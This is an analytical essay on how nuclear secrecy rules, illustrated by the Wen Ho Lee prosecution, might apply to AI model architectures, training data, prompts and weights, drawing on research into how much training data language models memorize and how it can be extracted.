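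None of this shows that the government used association or compilation. Files 12, 15 and 17 are archives, and the indictment gives a classification level for every file inside them. Each archive has the same level as its most sensitive file, as it would under the ordinary rule.

### Fifty-nine counts

A grand jury indicted Lee on December 10, 1999. Prosecutors charged the copying of each tape in four different ways, so the number of counts overstates the size of the case.

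| Counts | Charge | Each count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Tampering with Restricted Data | One archive |
| 20–29 | Removing Restricted Data | One tape |
| 30–39 | Acquiring Restricted Data | One tape |
| 40–49 | Unlawfully gathering national defense information | One tape |
| 50–59 | Unlawfully keeping national defense information | One tape |

The first 39 counts, under the Atomic Energy Act, were the most serious. They alleged that Lee intended both to injure the United States and to help a foreign country. The US attorney in New Mexico had warned that nobody had ever prosecuted a violation of the act and that intent would be hard to show. Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had no direct evidence that Lee passed secrets to a foreign government. The last 20 counts did not allege an intent to injure the country.

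The indictment is inconsistent about two tapes. Its narrative lists File 16, the Secret source code of Code K, on Tapes F and G, but its counts list File 15 instead. Tape G would be Secret according to the narrative but only Confidential according to the counts.

### What the collection was worth

The prosecution's main witness on the value of the files was Stephen Younger, who directed the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos. At a bail hearing in December 1999, he testified that the codes, their databases and the input files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, but only if they were combined with someone who knew how to use them. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

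Other government witnesses emphasized how complete the collection was. Reno and Freeh reported that weapon scientists were ready to testify that Lee took every significant piece of information a designer would want. Some of the sets were so large that the scientists rarely used them whole. An unnamed Energy Department official in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuke Secrets Deemed Vital to Scientist's Case* compared the files to a diary of the reasoning behind the blueprints that showed why designers had chosen one material over another.

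These are arguments about selection and completeness, which can justify classifying a compilation. But if the collection was much more dangerous than its parts, one might expect it to be classified at a higher level. Younger called it the gravest possible security risk, which sounds like the definition of Top Secret. The indictment, however, listed nothing above Secret and described the possible damage only as "serious". Either Younger exaggerated, or nobody with the authority to classify the collection as a compilation had done so.

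Lee's lawyers argued that the files were of "limited significance". They said the files had flaws, that nobody could understand them without user manuals Lee hadn't taken, and that the real blueprints were still in vaults. They also claimed that nearly all the information was in the open literature or easy to derive from it. According to Reno and Freeh, the defence experts admitted they had not examined the tapes.

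The argument about manuals is plausible for a large program written over decades. It is weaker for Code G, since File 13 included an index of the program's variables and control structures. Missing manuals would also make little difference to someone reading a deck for its dimensions.

Someone also claimed that 99 percent of the information in the codes was unclassified. Deputy Energy Secretary T.J. Glauthier responded at a U.S. Senate hearing, published as *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001). He accepted that the individual physics models and algorithms might be unclassified and that many were in the open literature, but testified that "the way they are assembled", along with classified databases and specific weapon configurations, was highly classified.

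This is probably the most direct official statement on which parts of a weapons code are secret. It doesn't show how much of the secrecy comes from combining the parts, because the databases and configurations he mentioned were already classified. The Cray version of Code A is better evidence, since the indictment listed it as Secret with no data files or decks alongside it.

The percentage is a poor measure in any case. If 99 pages of a 100-page file come from textbooks and the last page gives the dimensions of a warhead, the file is still secret even though 99 percent of it is unclassified.

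Glauthier also conceded that the tapes were "not a complete recipe" for a bomb, because they lacked critical information on engineering, metallurgy and making the materials. In a written statement for the same hearing, CIA Director George Tenet said his agency thought the files would be almost equivalent to a graduate course in weapon design, but that a country would still need nuclear material, factories and engineers. The files' usefulness would depend largely on what the recipient could already do.

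The two sides were partly answering different questions. The defence was right that the files alone wouldn't produce a bomb, and much of the physics was public. But the files could have saved years of research and testing for a country that already had the material and the engineers, as a technical expert told the FBI in April 1999. The Senate Judiciary Committee report harshly criticised the investigation but concluded that the government had correctly described the files as extremely sensitive.

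### Protect as Restricted Data

In April 2000, *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000) reported that none of the files had been marked Secret or Confidential when Lee copied them, which was a problem for the prosecution's account. The sensitive files were labeled "Protect as Restricted Data" (PARD), and officials raised their classification only after the laboratory had fired Lee.

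PARD was a handling rule for computer output that nobody had reviewed. According to a 1995 Los Alamos manual, it covered numerical results that a reader could not readily recognize as classified or unclassified, and it was used because there was so much output and so little of it was likely to be secret. A reviewer reading one page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than three years to get through 400,000 pages, and a busy laboratory produced new output every day.

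The rule was a compromise between security and convenience. Scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight, although they had to lock up Secret and Confidential papers. They didn't have to account for each printout they destroyed. But PARD material had to stay in secure areas, and nobody could move it to an unsecured computer. Robert Henson, a former weapon designer at Los Alamos, recalled that some of his own PARD papers once blew out of an open window.

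The PARD label hurt the prosecution in two ways. The laboratory's computers ranked PARD at five on a scale of nine, with Secret Restricted Data at nine, so the defence could ask why the "crown jewels" of the nuclear program had been in the middle of the scale. Lee's lawyers also complained that the indictment called the files Secret more than 20 times without disclosing that officials had assigned that level during the investigation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's chronology partly supports this complaint, recording that by October 4, 1999, the Energy Department had drafted a classification guide specifically for Lee's files and computer activity.

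Glauthier replied that files produced on the division's classified computers automatically received the PARD label because the department presumed they contained Secret Restricted Data. Seeing them required a Q clearance, and removing them required a review by a certified classifier. Lee skipped the review, and when classifiers eventually did it, they found the material was Secret.

The government had the better argument about whether the information was classified. Weapon design information is Restricted Data even before anyone reviews it, so a late review doesn't mean that the contents were harmless until then. The Congressional Research Service report *China* goes too far in describing the information as "not classified at the time". Broad found that both sides agreed the files contained nuclear secrets, and PARD material was classified by definition.

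The defence had a stronger point about Lee's state of mind. Most of the charges depended on his intent, and a scientist who had handled PARD printouts casually for years might not have thought of the files as the nation's most dangerous secrets. But he had labelled the files unclassified to move them, which even the PARD rules did not allow.

The label also seems to have been wrong for many of the files. It was meant for bulky output with a few secrets scattered through it. An input deck is short and may consist almost entirely of design details, and source code isn't output. Yet one of Lee's lawyers wrote that every file, including the data and input files, appeared to have had PARD protection. If so, the label is very weak evidence of what the laboratory thought of any particular file. The Energy Department already considered PARD outdated and risky, and ordered the laboratories to stop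 using it by June 30, 2002.

### One plea and no ruling

Lee's lawyers wanted the jury to see the complete files. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can decide that classified evidence is irrelevant or let the government substitute an unclassified summary. If the judge decides that the defence needs the original evidence, the government must disclose it or drop the charges that depend on it. Lawyers call the tactic of forcing this choice "graymail".

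To show that the collection was more than textbook physics, prosecutors would have had to explain what the secret parts added. Reno and Freeh told the Senate that disproving the claim about public sources would have required revealing even more classified information. Judge James Parker ruled for Lee in the first round, and the prosecutors expected to lose the next one. An FBI agent had also damaged his own credibility by giving inaccurate testimony about Lee.

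On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and the government dropped the other 58. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Lee agreed to answer questions under oath and take a polygraph about the missing tapes. Just before the plea, he disclosed that he had copied some of them.

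Parker apologized to Lee from the bench and said the executive branch had led him astray when he denied Lee bail. Lee's supporters believed that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity. The Senate Judiciary Committee report rejected that claim but questioned whether the government had used harsh jail conditions to force a confession.

No court appears to have ruled on how the files were classified. In December 1999 Parker found credible evidence that the files could do devastating harm if others obtained them, but he was deciding whether to release Lee on bail. His later ruling concerned what the defence could use at trial. Reno and Freeh described the plea as an admission that Lee had copied Secret Restricted Data onto a tape, but that admission was part of a bargain and covered only one tape. The plea ended the case before a jury could consider the rest. The classification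 levels in the table of archives therefore come from the Energy Department's review, which nobody tested at trial.

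## Architecture, training data and prompts compared with code, libraries and decks

Besides its architecture, training data and weights, an AI system has a prompt, the text that a user gives it. Some systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the prompt. Writers on AI and secrecy have mostly compared models with databases, but a weapons simulation offers a match for most of the parts:

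| Part of an AI system | Closest part of a simulation | Needed when the model runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General-purpose solver | Yes |
| Training software | General-purpose solver | No |
| Training data | Data library, or the test results behind a fitted constant | No |
| Prompt and attached documents | Input deck | Yes |
| Retrieval store | Input deck or data library | Only if the system searches one |
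| Weights | Disputed | Yes |

A classifier would look past these resemblances and ask what each file reveals.

### Architecture and training software

The formula for the drag on the model van was no use until the engineer had measured the drag coefficient. An architecture is a much longer formula with all of its constants left blank. A tiny one might be

*y* = *b*₂ + *W*₂ max(0, *b*₁ + *W*₁*x*)

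where *x* is a list of three inputs, the expression in brackets gives four intermediate values, and *y* is a single output. *W*₁ then holds 12 weights, *b*₁ and *W*₂ hold four each, and *b*₂ holds one, which makes 21. The architecture file records the formula and the sizes three, four and one, but none of the 21 numbers, so it contains no facts from the training data. Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from the company Meta, needs only about a page of settings to describe its 32 layers. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

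Anyone who publishes weights has to publish the architecture too, or nobody could run them. Much training software is also public. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a project in which the three weapons laboratories trained Llama models further on their own text. The laboratories used Torchtitan, a public training program from Meta that a bank could also use to train a customer-service chatbot.

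An architecture reveals less than a solver does. LULESH's code contains the laws of motion, so it calculates a correct blast wave as soon as someone compiles it, whereas a language model with random weights produces gibberish.

The leading AI companies, however, keep many of their newest designs and methods secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as an asset separate from the weights. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such know-how resembles the choice of approximations in a nuclear design code, but it is a trade secret, not classified information. It is also hard to keep separate from the weights, because a weights file normally lists the name and dimensions of each block of numbers, which is enough to work out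 the number and size of the layers.

Classifying general AI methods would be a much bigger step than classifying one design. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent and concludes that "research classification rests on unsteady footing" in law. Enforcement would also be difficult because people can develop AI on their own computers.

An architecture designed for a secret task can reveal something about that task. Suppose a museum trains a small network to detect burglars, and the architecture file labels the inputs as six door contacts, two floor mats and one camera. Even without the weights, a burglar who reads the file learns which sensors to avoid. The architecture of a network for a weapons problem could show which quantities its designers thought important. Deleting the labels would help, but the file would still show the number of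 inputs.

Much less information gets out if the developers only choose among standard designs. If they test 16 architectures on classified data and publish the best one, the choice reveals at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much as four yes-or-no answers. A reader could rarely connect those answers to a particular fact. But even one yes-or-no answer can be secret. Until 1962, for example, the government classified the fact that some thermonuclear weapons contain lithium.

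The use of a public model may be sensitive even if nothing in the model is. The DOE's topic list from the 1990s classified the fact that an unclassified code was used or useful for weapon design. But in August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, to speed up national security research. The announcement's opening doesn't mention weapon design, but the laboratory put Venado on the secure network so that scientists could use it for weapons research, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), which van der Weij quotes at length.

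The two positions are easier to reconcile if one asks what an outsider gains. There are many physics programs, but in 2025 o3 was one of a handful of leading models that any laboratory would have tried anyway. An outsider would gain more from a statement that a particular public model accurately predicts a particular property of a weapon, and a classifier might well treat that statement as the old list did.

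### Training data

Training data are the easiest part to classify, because each document keeps its own classification. A Secret report is still Secret after someone copies it into a folder with a million web pages, and the whole folder then needs the same protection, as Lee's mixed archives did. Before training, software converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can convert the tokens back into text, so they contain essentially the same information.

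The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this principle by requiring staff and contractors to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model. But the policy does not cover AI used for research or as part of a national security system, so much weapons work probably falls outside it.

A collection of entirely public documents could also become classified by compilation. A general copy of the web is unlikely to qualify, since nobody chose the pages for their bearing on weapons. But if a weapon designer collected every public paper on a subject and kept only the correct ones, readers could learn from the selection which papers to trust. Developers of public models could create a similarly revealing list by accident. If experts remove hazardous documents from the training data, their list of removed documents may be more sensitive than the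 original data.

In the best-known court case on combining public facts, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from interviews and public information. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government argued the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and that the judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

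Morland had worked out how the facts fitted together, which a collection of documents doesn't show. The case is therefore a better precedent for classifying a model's explanation of a weapon than for classifying the public documents the model learned from.

### Why a corpus is not a data library

A training corpus, like a data library, is a large store of information about the world, but a model uses its corpus only during training. The weapons laboratories could therefore start from Llama's weights without having Meta's training data. The program for the two aluminium plates, by contrast, looks up its equation-of-state table at every step and can't continue without it.

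The results of nuclear tests are a closer match for training data. A laboratory can fit a code's constants to the records of an underground test, then lock the records in a vault and keep using the code.

If a laboratory releases a solver but withholds a classified data library, the recipient still lacks something they need. Withholding the training corpus doesn't have the same effect once a developer has released the weights, because people can run the model without the corpus.

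The three weapons laboratories are relying on this property. Their datasets are hard to share, and Carlson says the aim is to "share the model without sharing the data", using a method called federated learning. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights. Software averages the three copies, and the next round starts from the average.

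If the laboratories return 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one weight, for instance, a simple average sets that weight to 0.4 in the shared model. Nobody could recover the three values from the average alone, but the computer that does the averaging receives all three. Each copy of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama takes up about 130 gigabytes.

Carlson lists about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers as training text, along with a much smaller set of the laboratories' own data, including about 150 million tokens from Sandia. Neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News states whether the laboratories' data were classified. But Si Hammond, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the newspaper that the agency would need to train and retrain models on classified datasets. The laboratories' executives signed a memorandum to let the laboratories exchange weights. All three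 already do classified work, so this exchange is a much easier case than a public release would be.

### Prompts and retrieval stores

A prompt is an AI system's closest equivalent to an input deck. The user writes it for one run, and anyone can read it without running the model. A prompt that gave a weapon's dimensions would be as classified as a deck with the same numbers, and a document attached to a prompt keeps its existing classification.

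A prompt can leave out far more than an input deck can. A simulation won't start without a geometry, but a chatbot will answer a one-line question using information from its weights, so the answer may contain information that was not in the prompt or any attachment.

Prompts can be revealing too. If a company's lawyers ask a chatbot about a rival's debts, patents and pension fund, anyone who sees all three questions will suspect a takeover. The Department of Energy policy covers this risk by requiring staff to check that each prompt, "whether independent or aggregated", respects the limits on what data the tool may receive. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask a derivative classifier or another classification expert before entering it.

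A retrieval store outlasts any single prompt. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and calculates a list of numbers for each one, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same for the user's question, then compares the question's list **a** with each passage's list **b**:

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (1, 0) would score 0.99 against a passage at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.24 against one at (0.2, 0.8). The software copies the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer.

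The store works more like a data library than the training corpus does, because the system keeps it between runs and looks things up in it. Its contents are ordinary documents, though, which a classifier can read and mark one at a time. Deleting a document prevents the system from retrieving it for later answers. But retrieval requires the documents themselves, so Carlson found it of limited use to laboratories that couldn't easily share them.

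US intelligence agencies already distinguish retrieval from training. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024. Under that guidance, an agency "modifies" a model by training it further, which changes the weights, and "augments" it by attaching a search tool or database, which leaves the weights unchanged. The paper is about the privacy of Americans' data, not nuclear secrets, but an official deciding what to classify would need the same distinction.

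### A Secret report and an unclassified model

The o3 model arrived at Los Alamos already trained. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's article. Suppose that a scientist on the classified network now attaches a Secret report and asks for a one-page summary. A typical system would handle the request like this:

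1. The software joins the report and the question into one long prompt and converts it into tokens.
2. The computer runs the tokens through the model and keeps the intermediate results in memory. Those results depend on the report, so the memory needs the same protection as the report.
3. The model produces the summary one token at a time. The computer adds each new token to the text before it calculates the next.
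4. The session ends and the computer clears its working memory. The report is still on file, probably along with the summary and a log of the conversation. The weights are the same numbers as before.

The laboratory could check the last point with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's entire contents. If the weights' checksum is the same before and after, nothing from the report has entered them. The weights would then stay unclassified, like the ordinary decks that scientists ran on secure computers in the 1990s. Staff would still have good reason not to carry the drive back out, because it might now contain other files.

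The summary is harder to classify than the weights. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input. That is a sensible default for the companies and agencies it addresses, but someone classifying nuclear information would look at what the summary reveals. The number of pages in a Secret report is unlikely to be secret, but a summary of two Confidential reports might connect facts that are Secret in combination.

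This assumes that the weights stay fixed. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the government's classification system, distinguishes "closed" AI systems, which change only when developers or administrators change them, from "open" ones, which may adjust their internal parameters in response to new information. In an open system, a classified prompt could influence the weights. The Decoder, reporting on a Pentagon plan to let companies train models on classified data, said that military models had so far only read such data, not learned from it.

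### Possible matches for the weights

Model weights resemble a data library, such as an equation-of-state table, because both are large files of numbers prepared in advance for a program to load. But each entry in the table has a definite meaning, such as the pressure of aluminium at a certain density and temperature, which a classification reviewer can compare with a guide, whereas a single weight usually has no meaning that anyone can look up.

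Feldman rejects the comparison with databases. He argues that training adjusts the weights to capture patterns and leaves no stored copy of a document to query or delete. He acknowledges that models sometimes memorize passages, but considers this increasingly manageable. His argument works well against the idea that weights are a collection of stored documents, but is less convincing against the comparison with the SESAME equation-of-state tables, which aren't records of individual experiments either.

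Weights also resemble the fitted constants in a code. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes training as a process that takes in an architecture and a dataset and produces fixed weights that "encode information derived from the training data". The same could be said of the 0.46 that the engineer calculated for the van. If the comparison holds, the source of the data matters, as it did for the 1997 review group, which wanted to classify new codes that developers had normalized to nuclear tests.

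However, the weights make up a much larger share of Llama than the normalization factors do of Code K. Code K would presumably still contain a good deal of physics without those factors, whereas Llama without its weights is a page of settings and some general-purpose software.

A third possibility is to treat the weights as a compilation, since they draw on an enormous number of documents and much of their value comes from that breadth. A Canisius University blog post argues that a model trained on several datasets will learn relationships between them, and that some of those relationships may deserve a higher classification than the original sources. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school says that a model trained on classified information may base its answers on that information without reciting it.

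If the concern is one specific connection between facts, association fits better than compilation. The choice would affect who makes the decision, since derivative classifiers have less authority over compilations. A basic objection to calling weights a compilation is that a model may retain some of its training documents almost word for word and only a trace of others, whereas a reader can turn to any page of a compiled document.

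Zhang and Henderson apply the Atomic Energy Act without settling on any of these comparisons. They suggest that published weights might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they exist, if people can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing the information, perhaps only its outputs would be classified. The distinction makes some practical sense, since a company can filter the answers of a model it runs on its own servers but has little control over weights that anyone can download. But two identical files could then have a different status depending on who holds them, whereas restricting access to a Secret report doesn't declassify it.

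## Whether model weights reveal the data they were trained on

Whether published weights could be "born secret" depends on whether people can retrieve secret information from them. Researchers have measured how much training material language models store, mostly because of disputes over copyright and privacy, and have found that the amount varies enormously between documents. Some models store a few whole books almost word for word but hardly a sentence of most others.

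### How a sentence gets into the weights

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The error that training reduces is called the loss:

*L* = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The training program adjusts each weight *w* accordingly:

change in *w* = −*η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

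Suppose the training text includes a notice that a village museum closes at 5:40 on Thursdays. Thousands of other notices also have a time after "closes at", so their adjustments to the weights add up and the model learns to predict a time there. Only one notice gives 5:40 as the time, and notices with other times soon cancel its small adjustment. But if the training text contains 50 copies of the museum's notice, they all adjust the weights in the same direction, and the model may well learn the exact time.

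To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model has to assign a probability close to 1 to each correct token, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 99 percent per token, a model reproduces a given 50-token passage about three times in five. At 90 percent it succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and at 50 percent practically never.

Near-copies of a sequence in the training data, like exact copies, make a model more likely to memorize it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on collections of email, code, books and other text. They compared the sequences a model had memorized with others that were about equally easy for it to learn. In one large group of sequences from mathematical web pages, short phrases from a memorized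 sequence typically appeared about 4,700 times elsewhere in the collection, compared with 35 times for phrases from the other sequences.

Text in a fixed format is easy to memorize. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models from six families and found that in most of them, code, mathematics and similar structured text made up the largest share of the memorized text. Input decks are also structured text, but a model could learn their standard layout from many examples without learning the numbers in any one deck, and the numbers are usually the secret part.

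### How much the weights can hold

Memorization of ordinary text is hard to measure, because a model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored it or may just be good at English. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) avoided this problem by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

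Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹, so a string holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If someone with access to the trained model needs only 200 more bits to write the string down, the model has stored the other 504. The researchers added strings until the total stored stopped rising, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight in models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

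*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had earlier estimated 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight for models trained on each fact 1,000 times. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each reduced this to 0.7 bits. This estimate and the later one measure slightly different things, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats them as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the higher figure gives

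8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained its Llama model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for roughly one bit per 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues estimate the corpus at about 7 terabytes, in which case the weights could hold at most one part in 2,000 of it. Their estimate seems low for that much plain text, and a larger corpus would make the share even smaller. AI companies are right that such a model can't be a copy of everything it was trained on.

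The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a small corpus. Sandia contributed about 150 million tokens of its own text to the model that the three weapons laboratories trained together. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes at most 17 bits to store, and the whole Sandia text takes at most 2.6 billion bits. The version of Llama with 70 billion weights could hold about 250 billion bits, nearly 100 times the size of the Sandia text.

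This is only an upper limit. Most of the capacity is presumably already in use, and Morris and colleagues measured it in models thousands of times smaller. But limited capacity is no reason to think that a model has not memorized a small classified corpus.

### Low averages and whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on individual documents in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50, and they counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

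By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table gives the share of two novels that three models could reproduce, passage by passage, with a probability of at least 1 percent.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
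| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The developers had trained all three models on Books3, so training on a book does not by itself determine whether a model memorizes it. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its opening words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

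These results can't be due to luck. The researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training ended. In one of them, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

An average over the whole corpus would hide a memorized classified collection even more thoroughly than it hides a memorized novel. If Llama memorized all of the Sandia text and nothing else, it would have memorized 150 million of 15 trillion tokens, or 0.001 percent. Someone who tested random passages would probably report that the model had memorized nothing.

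### Repetition, size and the order of training

The heavily memorized books are mostly popular ones, with copies and quotations all over the web. To separate the effect of fame from the effect of repetition, researchers have to control how often a text appears in the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch, inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into their training text between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up less than 0.1 percent of that text.

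The models memorized passages from popular and obscure books about equally well when the passages appeared equally often. The number of copies relative to the size of the corpus mattered much more. The same inserted text was memorized less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and the larger models needed fewer copies. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, someone who knew most of the person's details could use the 8-billion-weight model to pick out a missing one with close to 100 percent accuracy. The success rate was much lower for someone who knew only the name.

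Wei and colleagues also replaced the exact copies with paraphrases, and the models still learned the personal details. This may be the study's most important result for secrecy, because a weapons laboratory's files probably repeat the same facts in drawings, memos and successive drafts. A model could learn a fact from those files without being able to reproduce any of them.

Repeating an item in the training data exposes it more when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set of about 80,000 examples. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using three passes through the data. None of the models revealed many of the items that appeared only once. At ten appearances,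 Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64 percent of the planted items and Gemma 2 2B revealed 88 percent, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none. At 50 appearances, Gemma 3 1B revealed 62 percent.

No number of repetitions is therefore safe for every model. Borkar and colleagues found similarly wide variation between datasets. After a single pass of fine-tuning, a model with 1.4 billion weights had memorized 0.015 percent of sequences from ordinary web text but 4.6 percent of sequences from the energy company Enron's emails, which are full of repeated headers and disclaimers.

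Larger models memorize more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models were just better at guessing. A model with 1.3 billion weights correctly completed 40 percent of the test passages, which came from its own training data. A model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed 6 percent of the same passages. In the experiments by Borkar and colleagues, memorization grew in proportion to between *N*^0.39 and *N*^0.83, where *N* is model size, depending on the dataset, so a model ten times as large memorized roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much.

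Chen and colleagues found the same trend within each family, but memorization rates differed by up to 100 times between families. StarCoder, trained on code, memorized nearly 10 percent of the sampled sequences. A model's size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much it has memorized.

Weights are also more likely to reveal texts used late in training. In the *Hubble* experiments, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training could no longer be recovered by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread throughout. The weapons laboratories started with a finished public model and then trained it on their own documents, which is the order most likely to preserve those documents in the weights.

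### What a failed test leaves open

How much training data a laboratory can recover from a model depends heavily on the test, so a test that recovers nothing does not show that the weights are free of recoverable data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that natural prompts reproduced far less of the training text than prompts taken directly from it. Cooper and colleagues recovered about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with short prompts from the book and nearly 80 percent with longer ones.

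Training a model to refuse certain requests can also hide what it has stored. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which further fine-tuning led ChatGPT to output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* argues that although recovered text is evidence of memorization, a failed attempt to recover text doesn't prove that the model has memorized nothing.

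One can also detect that a document was in the training data without recovering any of it. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, and Morris and colleagues could sometimes identify training documents very reliably even when they could not extract a single passage. The test works best when the training set is small. Someone who had a leaked document could use such a test to check whether it was genuine, which is the kind of confirmation that the rules on Restricted Data forbid.

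### Networks that replace physics tables

Language models store documents as a side effect of learning to predict text, but a neural network trained to replace a table of material properties is meant to reproduce that table.

Weapons laboratories have published examples from unclassified research. In 2020, physicists at Livermore described neural networks that replaced one of the slowest parts of a laser fusion simulation, the calculation of how hot material absorbs and emits radiation. Researchers at Los Alamos have trained networks to represent equations of state. Small networks are attractive because they can be faster than a detailed atomic calculation or avoid the kinks that come from interpolating between table entries.

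Consider a made-up table of pressures for a harmless material at 200 densities and 200 temperatures, which makes 40,000 entries. A network to replace it might take the density and temperature as inputs, pass them through two layers of 64 values each, and output the pressure. It needs this many weights:

(2 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 4,417

Anyone who has the file can copy the table by running the network at all 40,000 combinations of density and temperature, which takes an ordinary laptop less than a second. This works even though nobody could find a pressure by reading the 4,417 numbers in the file. If the network is accurate to 1 percent, the copy is too, so an entry of 200 units would come back as between 198 and 202.

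The network would reveal entries it was not trained on. Developers normally hold back part of a table, say a tenth, train the network on the rest, and check its predictions against the part they held back. Pressure changes fairly smoothly with density and temperature, so a good network predicts the held-back entries correctly too. Under the definition that Morris and colleagues use, this is generalization rather than memorization. The distinction makes no difference to secrecy, because someone with the network can get the classified pressure either way.

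The network does omit a few things, such as the original grid and any small irregularities in the table. It also reveals only what its developers trained it to output. A network that gives average opacities would not reveal the detailed opacities behind them, just as a published table of averages doesn't.

What the weights reveal also depends on the range of the training data. A network trained only on the public, low-pressure part of an equation of state will still give answers at high pressure, but they may be nonsense. If a network was trained on the whole table, the developer can't make it safe by telling users to stay below a certain pressure, because anyone with the weights can enter a higher density.

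Extraction is harder if the network is embedded in a larger model that outputs only a final result, such as the temperature at the end of an experiment. The user sees the combined effect of many pressures and would have to work backwards to the individual pressures, like a scientist trying to explain the yield of a nuclear test. Whether that is possible depends on how many different cases the user can run.

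### Two copyright rulings

Courts have begun to decide whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on, and two European courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organization, over lyrics by nine German songwriters. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that OpenAI argued its models learn general patterns and don't store specific training data. The court found that the models had memorized the lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both the memorized text in the model and the text in the chatbot's answers as reproductions.

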